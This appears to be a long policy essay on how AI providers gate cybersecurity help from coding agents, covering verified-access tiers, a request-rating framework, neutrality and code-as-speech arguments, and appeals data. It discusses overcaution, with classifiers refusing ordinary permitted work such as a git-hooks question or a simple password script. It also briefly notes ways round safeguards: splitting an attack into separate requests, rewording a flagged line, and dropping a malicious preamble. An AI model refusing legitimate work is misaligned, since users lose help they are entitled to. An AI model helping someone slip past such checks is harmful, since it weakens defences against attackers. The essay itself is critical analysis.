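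The shop owner doesn't fit this scheme well. They don't regularly do security work, and Anthropic reserves penetration testing for Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Unless Anthropic counts the password script as routine checking, the shop owner's best option is probably to hire a testing firm. The firm would need Red Team Access and a separate approval to work for clients, even though the script is perhaps twenty lines long.

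OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had classified as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* now lists GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the more serious rating. Models with either rating have additional automated safeguards when developers call them from their own programs. If those safeguards detect enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may suspend access temporarily. If a customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's requests can lead to the whole organisation losing access.

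Trusted Access now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Red is for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research, and only businesses can apply. Businesses with Red access still need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, so someone has to switch them on after approval.

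Anthropic and OpenAI treat independent researchers differently. A researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, with safeguards set for defensive work. Daybreak Blue gives the same researcher fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red. OpenAI therefore loosens the rules on its newest models only for people who work for an approved company.

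Neither company sells this access to everyone who can pay. OpenAI tells customers that a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and one factor it weighs is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This factor has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous, and it seems likely to favour firms that are already prominent. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need a provider's permission to use the best models.

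Google is drafting a common standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it.

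Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored as serious if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A shared scale should make providers' reactions to a new jailbreak more predictable. It could also make their refusals more similar, which would leave a refused user with fewer alternatives.

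### Judging a request by its content

Identity checks don't help with the millions of people who will never apply, so providers still need a way to judge requests from strangers. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose judging a request by what it would technically accomplish. They object to bans on whole topics because these block too many defenders, and they distrust rules that depend on users' stated intentions because attackers can lie.

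To build their framework, security experts wrote sample requests and rated them while ignoring the stated purpose. The experts then looked for pairs of requests that had received the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, and revised the ratings until they could find no more obvious cases. Five remained:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
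- Offensive risk is how likely and how severe the harm would be, assuming that the user is malicious.
- Technical complexity is how much security expertise the model's response would demonstrate.
- Defensive benefit is how much the response could improve the security of the user or their organisation.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often honest people make this kind of request.

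Linder and colleagues estimate a response's value to an attacker from how much it raises the chance that an attack succeeds and how much harm the attack would do. Contribution and complexity together indicate the increase in the chance of success. A model that performs most of an expert's job raises a novice's chances a great deal, while one that runs an antivirus scan barely changes them. If a request could serve several attacks, the provider can average the estimates or take the worst. The value to defenders depends on the benefit of each response and how many people need it. Linder and colleagues assess danger one response at a time but add up benefits across all users because, they argue, a few attacks do most of the damage while defensive value is spread widely.

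In the main worked example, a user asks an agent with credentials for a company's cloud storage to find files whose names suggest passwords or keys, copy them to another location, and delete the last 24 hours of access logs. The experts rated the agent's contribution as meaningful because it would itself carry out the core of a theft, and the risk as medium because stolen credentials can lead to further break-ins. The work needs only about one to three years' security experience. The request has limited defensive benefit because an auditor may occasionally hunt for stray passwords but rarely has reason to delete the logs, so the experts expected few legitimate users to make it.

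Even with these ratings, each provider has to decide which requests to refuse, based on how much risk it will accept. Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it blocks the cloud request on both counts. It also blocks a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest security improvements, which the experts rated as medium risk even though it contributes almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues accept that this policy would block too much. Their most permissive policy allows requests with roughly the same contribution, risk, complexity and rarity as the cloud request if the defensive benefit is significant. The decision can therefore depend entirely on a judgement about how useful the work is to defenders.

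Current models can base the decision on weaker grounds. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two versions of the cloud request, which asked for the same actions and differed only in the preamble. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. The researchers point out that adding an openly malicious preamble changes the user's stated intent but not the technical substance of the request.

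Refusing someone who announces a crime is reasonable, but the user can get help by leaving the announcement out. The evidence is one request tried on three unnamed models, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Anthropic's written rules avoid part of the problem by counting stated intent only against the user. A declared malicious purpose rules out a request in every verified tier, while someone who claims to be a penetration tester is supposed to be blocked on Fable 5 until Anthropic has checked the claim.

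The framework isn't ready to replace a classifier. Experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task needed. Their guesses about how often legitimate users make a request should be replaced with data on real traffic, which providers have and outside researchers mostly don't. The framework can also give the same ratings to a request for advice and a request to carry out the job, which is a serious gap for coding agents because they carry out jobs. And because it rates each request alone, an attacker could still split an operation into separate requests, as in GTG-1002. For this reason, Linder and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and want providers to track sequences of requests as well.

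### The providers' reply to the charge of overreach

In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards overly broad. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, as saying that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic defends the broad blocking by saying that it let the company release a very capable model sooner.

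Anthropic made this defence most clearly in August, when it explained why it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. To narrow the filter, its staff had to rewrite the classifier's rules, consult experts, prepare new training data, retrain the classifier and check that it still caught dangerous requests. The new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, although Fable 5 still wouldn't help with much professional research.

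This is a good argument for a temporary filter. Most people never ask a coding agent to attack anything, and more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. A web designer got a better model weeks earlier and lost almost nothing. A penetration tester gained much less from the release, but could still use Opus 4.8 and so was no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. Anthropic also gained, because it could start charging for Fable 5 sooner.

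The record in cybersecurity is less reassuring than in biology. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by broadening the filter, and in October it still described its public models as blocking most cyber work, though it said it was trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Much of the relief has come through verification, which helps only people who apply and qualify. The argument from speed also weakens with time. A delay of weeks or months from June would probably have ended by December, so an unreleased Fable 5 is no longer the obvious alternative to a broad filter. But Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and it could make the same argument for each new model.

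## The case against letting toolmakers decide what gets built

Most programming tools work the same way whatever the user is building. A compiler, which turns written code into a program that a computer can run, handles ransomware and a hospital's booking system alike, and its maker never learns what it was used for. If someone uses the compiler to commit fraud, the police and the courts deal with the fraudster. A classifier that screens requests to a coding agent has to predict misuse before it happens, under rules that nobody voted on. People who want coding agents to work like compilers generally still want rules, but they want legislatures to write them and courts to apply them after the event, when the accused person can answer.

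In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, points out that anyone may build a computer or make paper without having to ensure that it is used only for good. He would regulate risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, but not the general tool. However, the law is weak protection against some attackers, because American courts can do little to hackers working for a foreign state, such as the GTG-1002 group.

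The case against refusals combines arguments about neutrality, freedom to build and concentrated power. These arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

### Neutrality and essential services

EFF argues that companies running essential internet infrastructure should not remove content unless the law requires it. It reasons that a person refused by an essential service may have no other way to get online, and that these companies are badly placed to judge harm. EFF also expects people to abuse any new method of censorship eventually, often at the expense of those with the least power. Its example is Switter, a site where sex workers could vet clients, which Cloudflare stopped serving in 2018 while trying to understand a new anti-trafficking law.

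Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in Persuasion, argues that a company that never judges its customers can refuse every demand to drop one on the same ground. Once it makes an exception, it has to explain why the next case is different. After Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, the number of authoritarian governments asking it to stop protecting human rights groups rose sharply, and they often quoted Cloudflare's own justification.

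Neutrality is a heavy demand, so it matters which services count as essential. EFF (2022) sorts them by what happens to someone they refuse.

| EFF's category | Examples | Alternatives for someone refused |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially infrastructure | Undersea cables, internet exchange points, basic protocols | None that mean much |
| Pretty much infrastructure | Payment processors, certificate authorities, app stores | Some, but unrealistic without unusual skill or resources |
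| Not really infrastructure | CDNs, security services, analytics | Usually easy to get, if less polished |

EFF had earlier counted CDNs as essential. It ranked them as less essential after Kiwi Farms came back using free software, with slightly slower pages. This let EFF applaud Cloudflare's decision without giving up the principle. EFF also accepts that how essential a service is can change over time and may depend on the resources of the person refused.

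EFF's list doesn't include coding agents. An agent probably belongs in the lowest category for a professional programmer, who has other ways to get the code written. For someone like the small shop owner, it is closer to an app store, especially if the provider closes the whole account. EFF doesn't think ordinary people can realistically generate their own security certificates, and by that standard the shop owner can't realistically learn to program or run an open-weight model either. EFF's principle therefore gives a provider only a weak duty of neutrality when it handles a single request, and a stronger one when it bans a user. The duty would grow if fewer people learned to write code.

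The best reply to the neutrality argument is that a coding agent, unlike a compiler, supplies skill. A compiler is useful only to someone who has written a program, so dangerous projects are left to people who have spent years learning how to carry them out. An agent can write an exploit for a user who couldn't, so it does more than the companies EFF's principle was meant for, which carry or support what their customers have made.

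This reply is convincing when the user couldn't do the work without the agent's skill. It does little to justify blocking the shop owner's password script, which any competent programmer could write in a few minutes. The agent's skill also helps defenders, and the people with the least security expertise have the most to gain from it.

### Freedom to build

Long before his essay on infrastructure companies, Jonathan Zittrain tried to explain why personal computers and the internet produced so many inventions. In *The Generative Pattern* (2008), he calls a system "generative" if it can produce unanticipated change through "unfiltered contributions" from many kinds of people. The internet's designers made few assumptions about what people would do with it, so email, the web and video streaming could all run on the same basic protocol without anyone having to redesign it.

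Zittrain lists five features that make a technology generative:

- Leverage is how much easier it makes a difficult job.
- Adaptability is how many different jobs people can turn it to.
- Ease of mastery is how quickly newcomers can learn to use and change it.
- Accessibility is how easily people can get hold of it and of the information they need to use it.
- Transferability is how easily people can pass on what they make with it.

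Lego is adaptable and easy to master but has little leverage, since it only makes plastic models. A coding agent has a great deal of leverage, adaptability, ease of mastery and transferability, though perhaps less accessibility. Someone with no training can describe a program in plain English, and anyone can copy the resulting code. But the provider filters what people can build with it. On Zittrain's premises, the loss from this filtering is hard to see, because the most valuable uses are often ones the toolmaker didn't foresee, and nobody can list the programs that people gave up on.

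On this account, the problem is toolmakers screening what people build, not closed ownership. Zittrain counts Windows as generative because outsiders can write almost anything to run on it. The TiVo video recorder used free software but ran only code its maker approved. A company could therefore keep its model secret and still offer a generative coding agent, as long as it didn't screen what people built.

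In *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2006) warned that a computer open to anyone's code is also open to malicious code, and that frightened consumers would start to prefer locked-down devices. He thought opposing every new control would make this more likely. One of his suggestions was a computer with a "safe" mode and an "experimental" mode. Verified access is a little like that, except that a provider decides who gets the looser mode, whereas users of Zittrain's computer would have switched modes themselves.

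Free-software advocates make a stricter demand, that users be free to run a program for any purpose. Richard Stallman, the movement's founder, calls this freedom 0 and defends it in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. His main premise is that people disagree about ethics. An animal-rights group once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spine, and Stallman, who supports medical experiments on animals, would not want to be bound by it. If every developer added conditions like this, a user would have to check hundreds of licences before starting a job. Stallman compares such conditions to selling pens with rules about what the buyer may write. People who use free software to commit fraud are still subject to the law.

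Stallman also thinks usage conditions fail in practice, because a government that tortures people will ignore a software licence. That objection doesn't apply to coding agents, because a classifier can stop a request whether or not anyone goes to court. If the classifier works, his complaint that developers shouldn't have such power over users becomes more serious.

He concedes, however, that developers may choose which functions to build and have no obligation to write features that serve activities they disapprove of. A provider could use this concession to argue that it hasn't built a ransomware feature. That argument is fairly plausible when a model declines because of its training. It is less plausible when a classifier blocks requests to a model that can already do the work, particularly if verified customers get the same model with fewer blocks. That looks much more like a rule about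 who may use a function than a decision not to build it.

### Code as speech

American programmers have also gone to court over the freedom to publish code. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the form of a program that people can read, but US export rules required him to get a government licence first.

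In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) treated the encryption export rules as a licensing scheme for publication. The majority found that source code counted as expression because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the scheme was unconstitutional because officials had boundless discretion and applicants had no right to a prompt decision or judicial review. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

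Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. In 2000, another appeals court went further and protected source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001, a third upheld a ban on distributing code that unlocked DVDs. It held that commands to a computer are never protected speech, although code that programmers share with each other can be.

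The newest appeals ruling is narrower still. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, judges have to consider what kind of code it is, what it's for, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printing guns, lost because its complaint included too little about the files for the court to answer these questions. Krause also noted that a law against distributing ransomware isn't automatically unconstitutional.

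Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November and shows no decision yet on whether to hear the case.

Even a sweeping victory for Defense Distributed wouldn't give users a right to an agent's help. The First Amendment restrains governments, and Anthropic is a private company. Bernstein could sue because federal officials were keeping him from publishing. If a classifier blocks someone's encryption program, no official has stopped them from writing and publishing it themselves. Bernstein had also already written his program, and the right to publish code is different from a right to have somebody else write it.

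Code-as-speech law may help providers more than their users. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that Krause's ruling improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for their code against the state. If a law ordered a provider to write exploits on request, the provider could argue that the government was forcing it to speak. Apple argued this in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and no court ruled on the argument.

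The best reply to the argument from freedom to build is that providers should be free to decline work. A freelance programmer may turn down a job for reasons of conscience, and it isn't obvious why a programmer should lose that freedom by joining a company. Brown says even infrastructure companies are within their rights to drop customers, and she opposes laws that would make them serve everyone, although she wants them to stay neutral by custom.

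But a right to refuse doesn't make every refusal wise. The comparison with a freelancer also gets weaker as a provider's rules apply to more people whose ethical views are as reasonable as its own.

### Concentrated power

Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is incapable of harm, so a company that wants to guarantee safety must keep the full model to itself and give everyone else a restricted service. People with the full model can do more than people with the service, including building a better model, so the gap between them widens with each generation. Google, for example, had already used AI to design neural networks. Howard expects people who crave power to respond by stealing models, training their own or getting jobs that give them access to the full model.

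In 2023 Howard argued against government licences for AI developers. He applied the same argument to Anthropic in June 2026, when Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on AI research. Willison (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic was using the top model for frontier research while restricting others who tried to do the same. Anthropic had largely accepted Howard's premise, since it justified the limits partly by its models' growing ability to speed up their own development.

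Howard proposed that if the leading lab sincerely wants to slow AI down, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said the frontier would then stand still by definition, but the second-best lab could use the best model to build a better one. Howard's rule might stop one company from pulling away, but it could easily speed up the field. This weakens his test more than his own position, because he doesn't want a slowdown himself.

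Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, sees the limits as Anthropic's attempt to entrench its lead. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he estimates that Anthropic released the model to the public more than two months after it finished training it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release. Before the public release, Anthropic and its chosen partners had a capability that their competitors lacked. Lambert doesn't think any single company can keep control of such a powerful technology for long. He expects governments to want it either under their own control or open to everyone, and he prefers it open.

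In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, questions Anthropic's right to make its rule more than the rule's merits. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," he writes. He takes the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks seriously, but worries that scientists will soon need a few companies' permission to work at the frontier, and that fewer people will be able to find those companies' mistakes.

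Some people who work on AI safety share this worry. One such person's essay, *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), argues that the loss of liberty in the McCarthy era and under the US National Security Agency's expanded surveillance wasn't worth it, even though there were real Soviet spies and real terrorists. The essay accepts safeguards, provided that people keep checking how large the risks are and whether the safeguards work.

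The reply is that unrestricted release also shifts power, towards attackers. Howard answers that most people aren't "Bad Guys", and that society is safer when all its experts can use the best tools against the few who are. That may be true in the long run, but in the short run an attacker needs only one unpatched system, while defenders have to find and repair all of theirs. A criminal gang can put a powerful model to work on the first day, while the shop owner has no security staff to do the same. Howard admits that fixing a weakness can be a big job even after someone has identified it.

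Rising training costs also affect Howard's argument. In 2023 he estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford, and concluded that restrictions were pointless. Konwinski now puts the cost in the billions. Far fewer attackers can train their own frontier model at that price, so restricting access may do more good than Howard expected. The higher price also shuts out many honest competitors, which makes his warning about concentration more pressing.

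The warning counts more against blocking AI research, which can directly protect the provider's lead, than against blocking ransomware, which doesn't help the provider build a better model. Lambert himself calls the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent. Dual-use security work is somewhere in between, because companies with verified access gain an advantage over those without it.

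Dropping every refusal wouldn't do much about concentration, because the provider would still own the model and could bring the refusals back the next day. Howard and Lambert want open models for this reason, and Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. The reply about attackers is hardest to answer for open-weight models, since a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

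## The case for reasons and appeals, and the appeals that exist

Some people accept that companies will refuse some requests, and care more about how they do it. They think a private refusal can be legitimate if the company publishes its rules, blocks no more than it needs to, tells the user why, and reconsiders when the user objects. Courts and public agencies also make decisions that people dislike, and much of their authority comes from how they make those decisions.

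*A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation* (Goodman, 2024) makes this case for the infrastructure companies that websites depend on. Goodman accepts the main complaints about these companies: they tend to take down innocent material along with the harmful, they disclose little, and removing content exposes them to more government pressure. But Goodman treats these as reasons to regulate the companies' decisions, not to forbid them. Under Goodman's proposal, the companies would normally leave content alone and act only in limited cases, under rules of procedure.

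### What fair procedure would require

Goodman draws on two sets of principles. Under the Santa Clara Principles, which academics and campaign groups first published in 2018, a company should report how many posts and accounts it acts against, tell each affected user which rule it applied, and let them appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision. Apple, Meta and Google have endorsed these principles. Goodman prefers the less famous Manila Principles of 2015 because they also cover infrastructure companies, while the Santa Clara Principles mainly address social networks.

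Under the Manila Principles, a company should use the least restrictive measure that works, and weigh the harm the measure would prevent against the harm it would cause. Goodman adds that a company with little direct knowledge of the facts should act only where the danger is obvious without much context, and should be more careful the fewer competitors it has.

Some refusals by coding agents pass these tests more easily than others. Ransomware is dangerous whoever asks for it, but how dangerous the shop owner's password script is depends on whose login page it is for. Visible fallback is a mild measure, whereas closing an account is drastic and would usually fail the test if the provider had not tried a warning first.

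Under the Manila Principles, users should also have a chance to be heard before a decision, or soon afterwards if a prior hearing is impractical. A provider can usually hear from a user before closing an account, but not before a classifier acts partway through an answer. OpenAI partly meets this standard for developers who call its models from their own programs. It says that if a developer gives each user a separate identifier, human review and warnings come before it cuts off an individual.

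Reasons can help attackers as well as honest users. If a message identified the line that triggered the classifier, an attacker could rewrite that line and try again. This is a good argument for keeping the trigger secret but a weak one for hiding the rule, since Anthropic has already published its four categories. Anthropic could tell the shop owner that it blocks password-guessing tools for unverified users without revealing anything that isn't already on its website.

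Infrastructure companies have mostly fallen well short of these standards. A few days after Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, Rosenzweig and Stoughton (2022), in *The Lack of Content Moderation Transparency*, reported that fewer than half of the internet companies they had studied published any transparency reports, and that almost none of those reports covered decisions about content. Cloudflare's covered only legal requests, such as copyright notices and subpoenas, so readers could not learn how often it dropped a site over its content. Rosenzweig and Stoughton thought the Kiwi Farms decision looked justified, but they objected that outsiders could not compare it with the company's other decisions.

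### Whether European law applies

The European Union has turned some of these principles into legal duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), usually called the DSA, a user may be entitled to three things:

- A statement of reasons, under Article 17, when a company restricts the user's content or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms.
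- An internal complaint system, under Article 20, in which the company must reverse unfounded decisions promptly and may not leave the outcome to automation alone.
- An outside dispute body, under Article 21, which the user can choose from those that national regulators have certified.

The first duty applies to hosting services, which include web hosts and cloud companies, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The other two apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public. Goodman points out that these two duties therefore don't cover most infrastructure companies. A user can also complain to a national regulator about a breach of the *Digital Services Act* and claim compensation for damage it caused, but only if the duty applied to the company.

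A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores users' prompts and the customised versions of ChatGPT they build. The same reasoning would cover any coding agent that keeps its users' conversations. This isn't settled law, though, and scholars still disagree about whether ordinary search engines, which also store queries, count as hosting services.

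Even if a coding agent is a hosting service, Article 17 does not fit refusals well, because it covers restrictions on information that the user provided. When an agent declines to write the password script, it withholds the script but leaves the shop owner's own words in place. The article fits a closed account much better, because it also covers suspending a service over something the user submitted. The complaint system and the dispute body are even less likely to apply, since an agent working in a private repository distributes nothing to the public.

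The providers' filings are consistent with this reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised versions, a developer forum and the video tool Sora, but not Codex or the service that lets developers call OpenAI's models from their own programs. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of the Claude.ai website and doesn't mention Claude Code. Both companies have an interest in reading the law narrowly, and a regulator or court could read it more broadly. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that applying the DSA to generative AI could be worthwhile even though the law doesn't fit the technology very well.

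For now, a developer whose coding agent refuses a request probably has no right under the DSA to a reason or an appeal, and depends on what the provider chooses to offer.

### A blocked request at Anthropic

In April 2026 a security blogger asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code. The blogger published the reply in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Claude Code said the request appeared to violate the Usage Policy and had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". It suggested editing the message, starting a new session or switching to an older model, and linked to a form for the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's verified-access scheme.

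The blogger therefore learned the general subject of the rule, but not which rule it was or what in a question about git hooks had triggered it. They filled in the form, and Anthropic approved them a few days later. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications or ask for more information within seven business days.

Anthropic lists general factors that may count against an applicant, including the kind of work they do, the legal environment they operate in and whether Anthropic can verify their identity. Its October rules include no commitment to tell rejected applicants which factor was decisive, and no appeal process.

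Approved users have a better route. In September Anthropic warned a successful applicant, in an email headed *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that its safeguards might still block legitimate work. If that happened, the customer should first check that they were using the approved account and that the task wasn't in the prohibited category. They could then submit a "false positive escalation form", and Anthropic's staff would review the specific block. This is close to a real appeal against a refusal, but the email sets no deadline and doesn't say whether a user whose appeal succeeds will have the original request answered. The shop owner isn't in the programme and so wouldn't have received the email.

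Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes three ways to contest a decision. A banned user can log in to the closed account and fill in an appeal form, members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click "Request a review", and anyone who disputes a warning can send an email. The company's Safeguards team, which also writes and enforces the policies, handles the appeals and reviews. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal and gives no target response time.

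*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post from April 2026, describes a ban that may have been a mistake. The company that wrote it said Anthropic had banned its whole organisation without notice, including its administrators' email addresses, so they couldn't check usage or billing. The company wondered whether a conversation about fertiliser or GPS satellites was the cause, and had tried several channels without getting a reply. This is only the company's account, and Anthropic may have had a reason that it didn't share. But a company can't correct its behaviour or write a useful appeal if it has to guess why it was banned.

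### A blocked request at OpenAI

In Codex, some security requests trigger a notice that they need additional safety checks, which can take extra time. A second automated check then runs, and either the answer continues or the user sees "This content can't be shown".

OpenAI says the cause can be the request itself or a high volume of recent requests that its systems considered risky. In the second case, the checks may run on every request from the account for an indefinite period. The notice looks the same in both cases, so the shop owner couldn't tell whether the password script or requests from last week had caused it. OpenAI adds that the notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

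OpenAI suggests narrowing a blocked request to a defensive goal and leaving out unnecessary detail about exploits. A user who thinks the block is a mistake can click a thumbs-down button, which sends feedback but doesn't immediately lift the checks on the account. If OpenAI keeps blocking clearly harmless work, the user can write to its support team with the exact message, the time and the request's ID.

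Developers who call OpenAI's models from their own programs receive an error labelled "cyber_policy", and may lose access to the model for seven days. In its one sentence on appeals, OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner. It doesn't say there how quickly support will answer, so the suspension may well end before the appeal does. The seven-day limit still protects users somewhat, because a mistaken suspension ends even if nobody reads the complaint.

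Individuals who want verified access at OpenAI need a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key before the company will check their identity. OpenAI gives no target time for the final decision. If the check fails, some users can try again, but support staff can't override the result or "provide details about the checks behind the result", so a refused applicant has no one to appeal to.

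OpenAI also removed some individual users' access because of a technical problem in its own verification system. It apologised and told them to apply again under its current requirements, without guaranteeing that they would get their access back. The problem may have let in people who didn't qualify, so restoring everyone's access automatically might have been wrong, but users who had done nothing wrong had to repeat the application process.

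Developers whose accounts OpenAI closes or flags can use an appeal form, and several have described the results on its community forum. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer writes that OpenAI deactivated their account on 21 June 2026 and then sent a final rejection of their appeal. They say they had only been testing the security of their own team's app. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another developer asks for reasons that people can learn from, after OpenAI told them only that its decision stood. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a third developer, who got a warning after what they describe as ordinary web-page work, complains that an AI system reviewed the appeal and "just said 'No'".

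People who break the rules can write posts like these too, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them. It's also unclear whether software decided the third appeal. The suspicion is understandable, because OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the company's official contact point for European users, although they can also telephone.

### Applying for an exemption and appealing a decision

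When Claude Code blocked the question about git hooks, it offered a way to apply for an exemption. A user who applies is asking the provider to treat them differently in future because of who they are, whereas a user who appeals is asking it to review whether its past decision was correct.

Applying for an exemption may be enough for a professional penetration tester, but it suits other people less well. The blogger had to register for a security programme to ask about an ordinary feature of a programming tool. The shop owner, who doesn't do security work, would have to claim to do it to finish a login page. Exemptions also don't fix the classifier. If it misclassifies questions about git hooks, the next developer who asks one will be blocked too, whereas a provider that upheld an appeal would at least learn that something was wrong.

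Even if the shop owner could appeal to an Anthropic employee, the employee might agree that the blocked script was harmless and still uphold the block, because the company deliberately blocks such scripts for unverified users as a safety margin. The shop owner's objection is to the width of that margin, which neither company's appeal routes cover. GitHub's public consultation on its exploit policy was better suited to such a complaint, since it let researchers argue about the rule before GitHub applied it. Users can also protest in public, as they did over silent degradation, which leaves users nothing to appeal.

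### What the published numbers show

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals against account bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives figures for the second half of 2024. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic counted 1.45 million bans, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* repeats its appeal figures.

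| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less careful about whom it bans, or more willing to admit mistakes. The mix of cases may also have changed, because the total includes both people banned for breaking the Usage Policy and people banned for other reasons, such as signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Without a breakdown by reason, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

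Anthropic restored tens of thousands of accounts on appeal, which is good evidence that appeals aren't a formality. But the figures don't show how often Anthropic bans people wrongly, because users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans. Many of the rest were probably spammers and fraudsters who didn't expect an appeal to succeed. If even 1% of the unappealed bans were mistaken, that would be about 110,000 accounts, more than twice the number Anthropic restored.

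OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. The company reports complaints in the data tables that accompany its DSA report, but that report doesn't list Codex among the services it covers.

Neither company's transparency page shows how many users challenged a blocked request, how many of those challenges succeeded, or how many applicants for verified access the company turned away. Anthropic is fairly open about closed accounts compared with the infrastructure companies that Rosenzweig and Stoughton studied. But both companies are about as opaque on refusals as Cloudflare was in 2022.

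### Why appeals can't correct a classifier

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argues in "Content Moderation as Systems Thinking" (2022) that regulators should look at how a company designs and checks its whole moderation system. She thinks reformers ask for more hearings and appeals because they wrongly picture moderation as a court applying a rule to one post at a time. Large platforms make far too many decisions for that approach. Most errors come from earlier choices, such as which tools to use and which mistakes to tolerate, and correcting one post doesn't change those choices.

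This applies even more to a classifier that screens every request. The cautious classifier in the made-up example wrongly blocked about 50,000 of every million security requests. If the affected users appealed as often as people whom Anthropic bans, they would file about 1,750 appeals. Even if every appeal succeeded, more than 48,000 harmless requests would stay blocked. Users would probably appeal less often than that, since rewording a request takes a minute and an appeal can take days.

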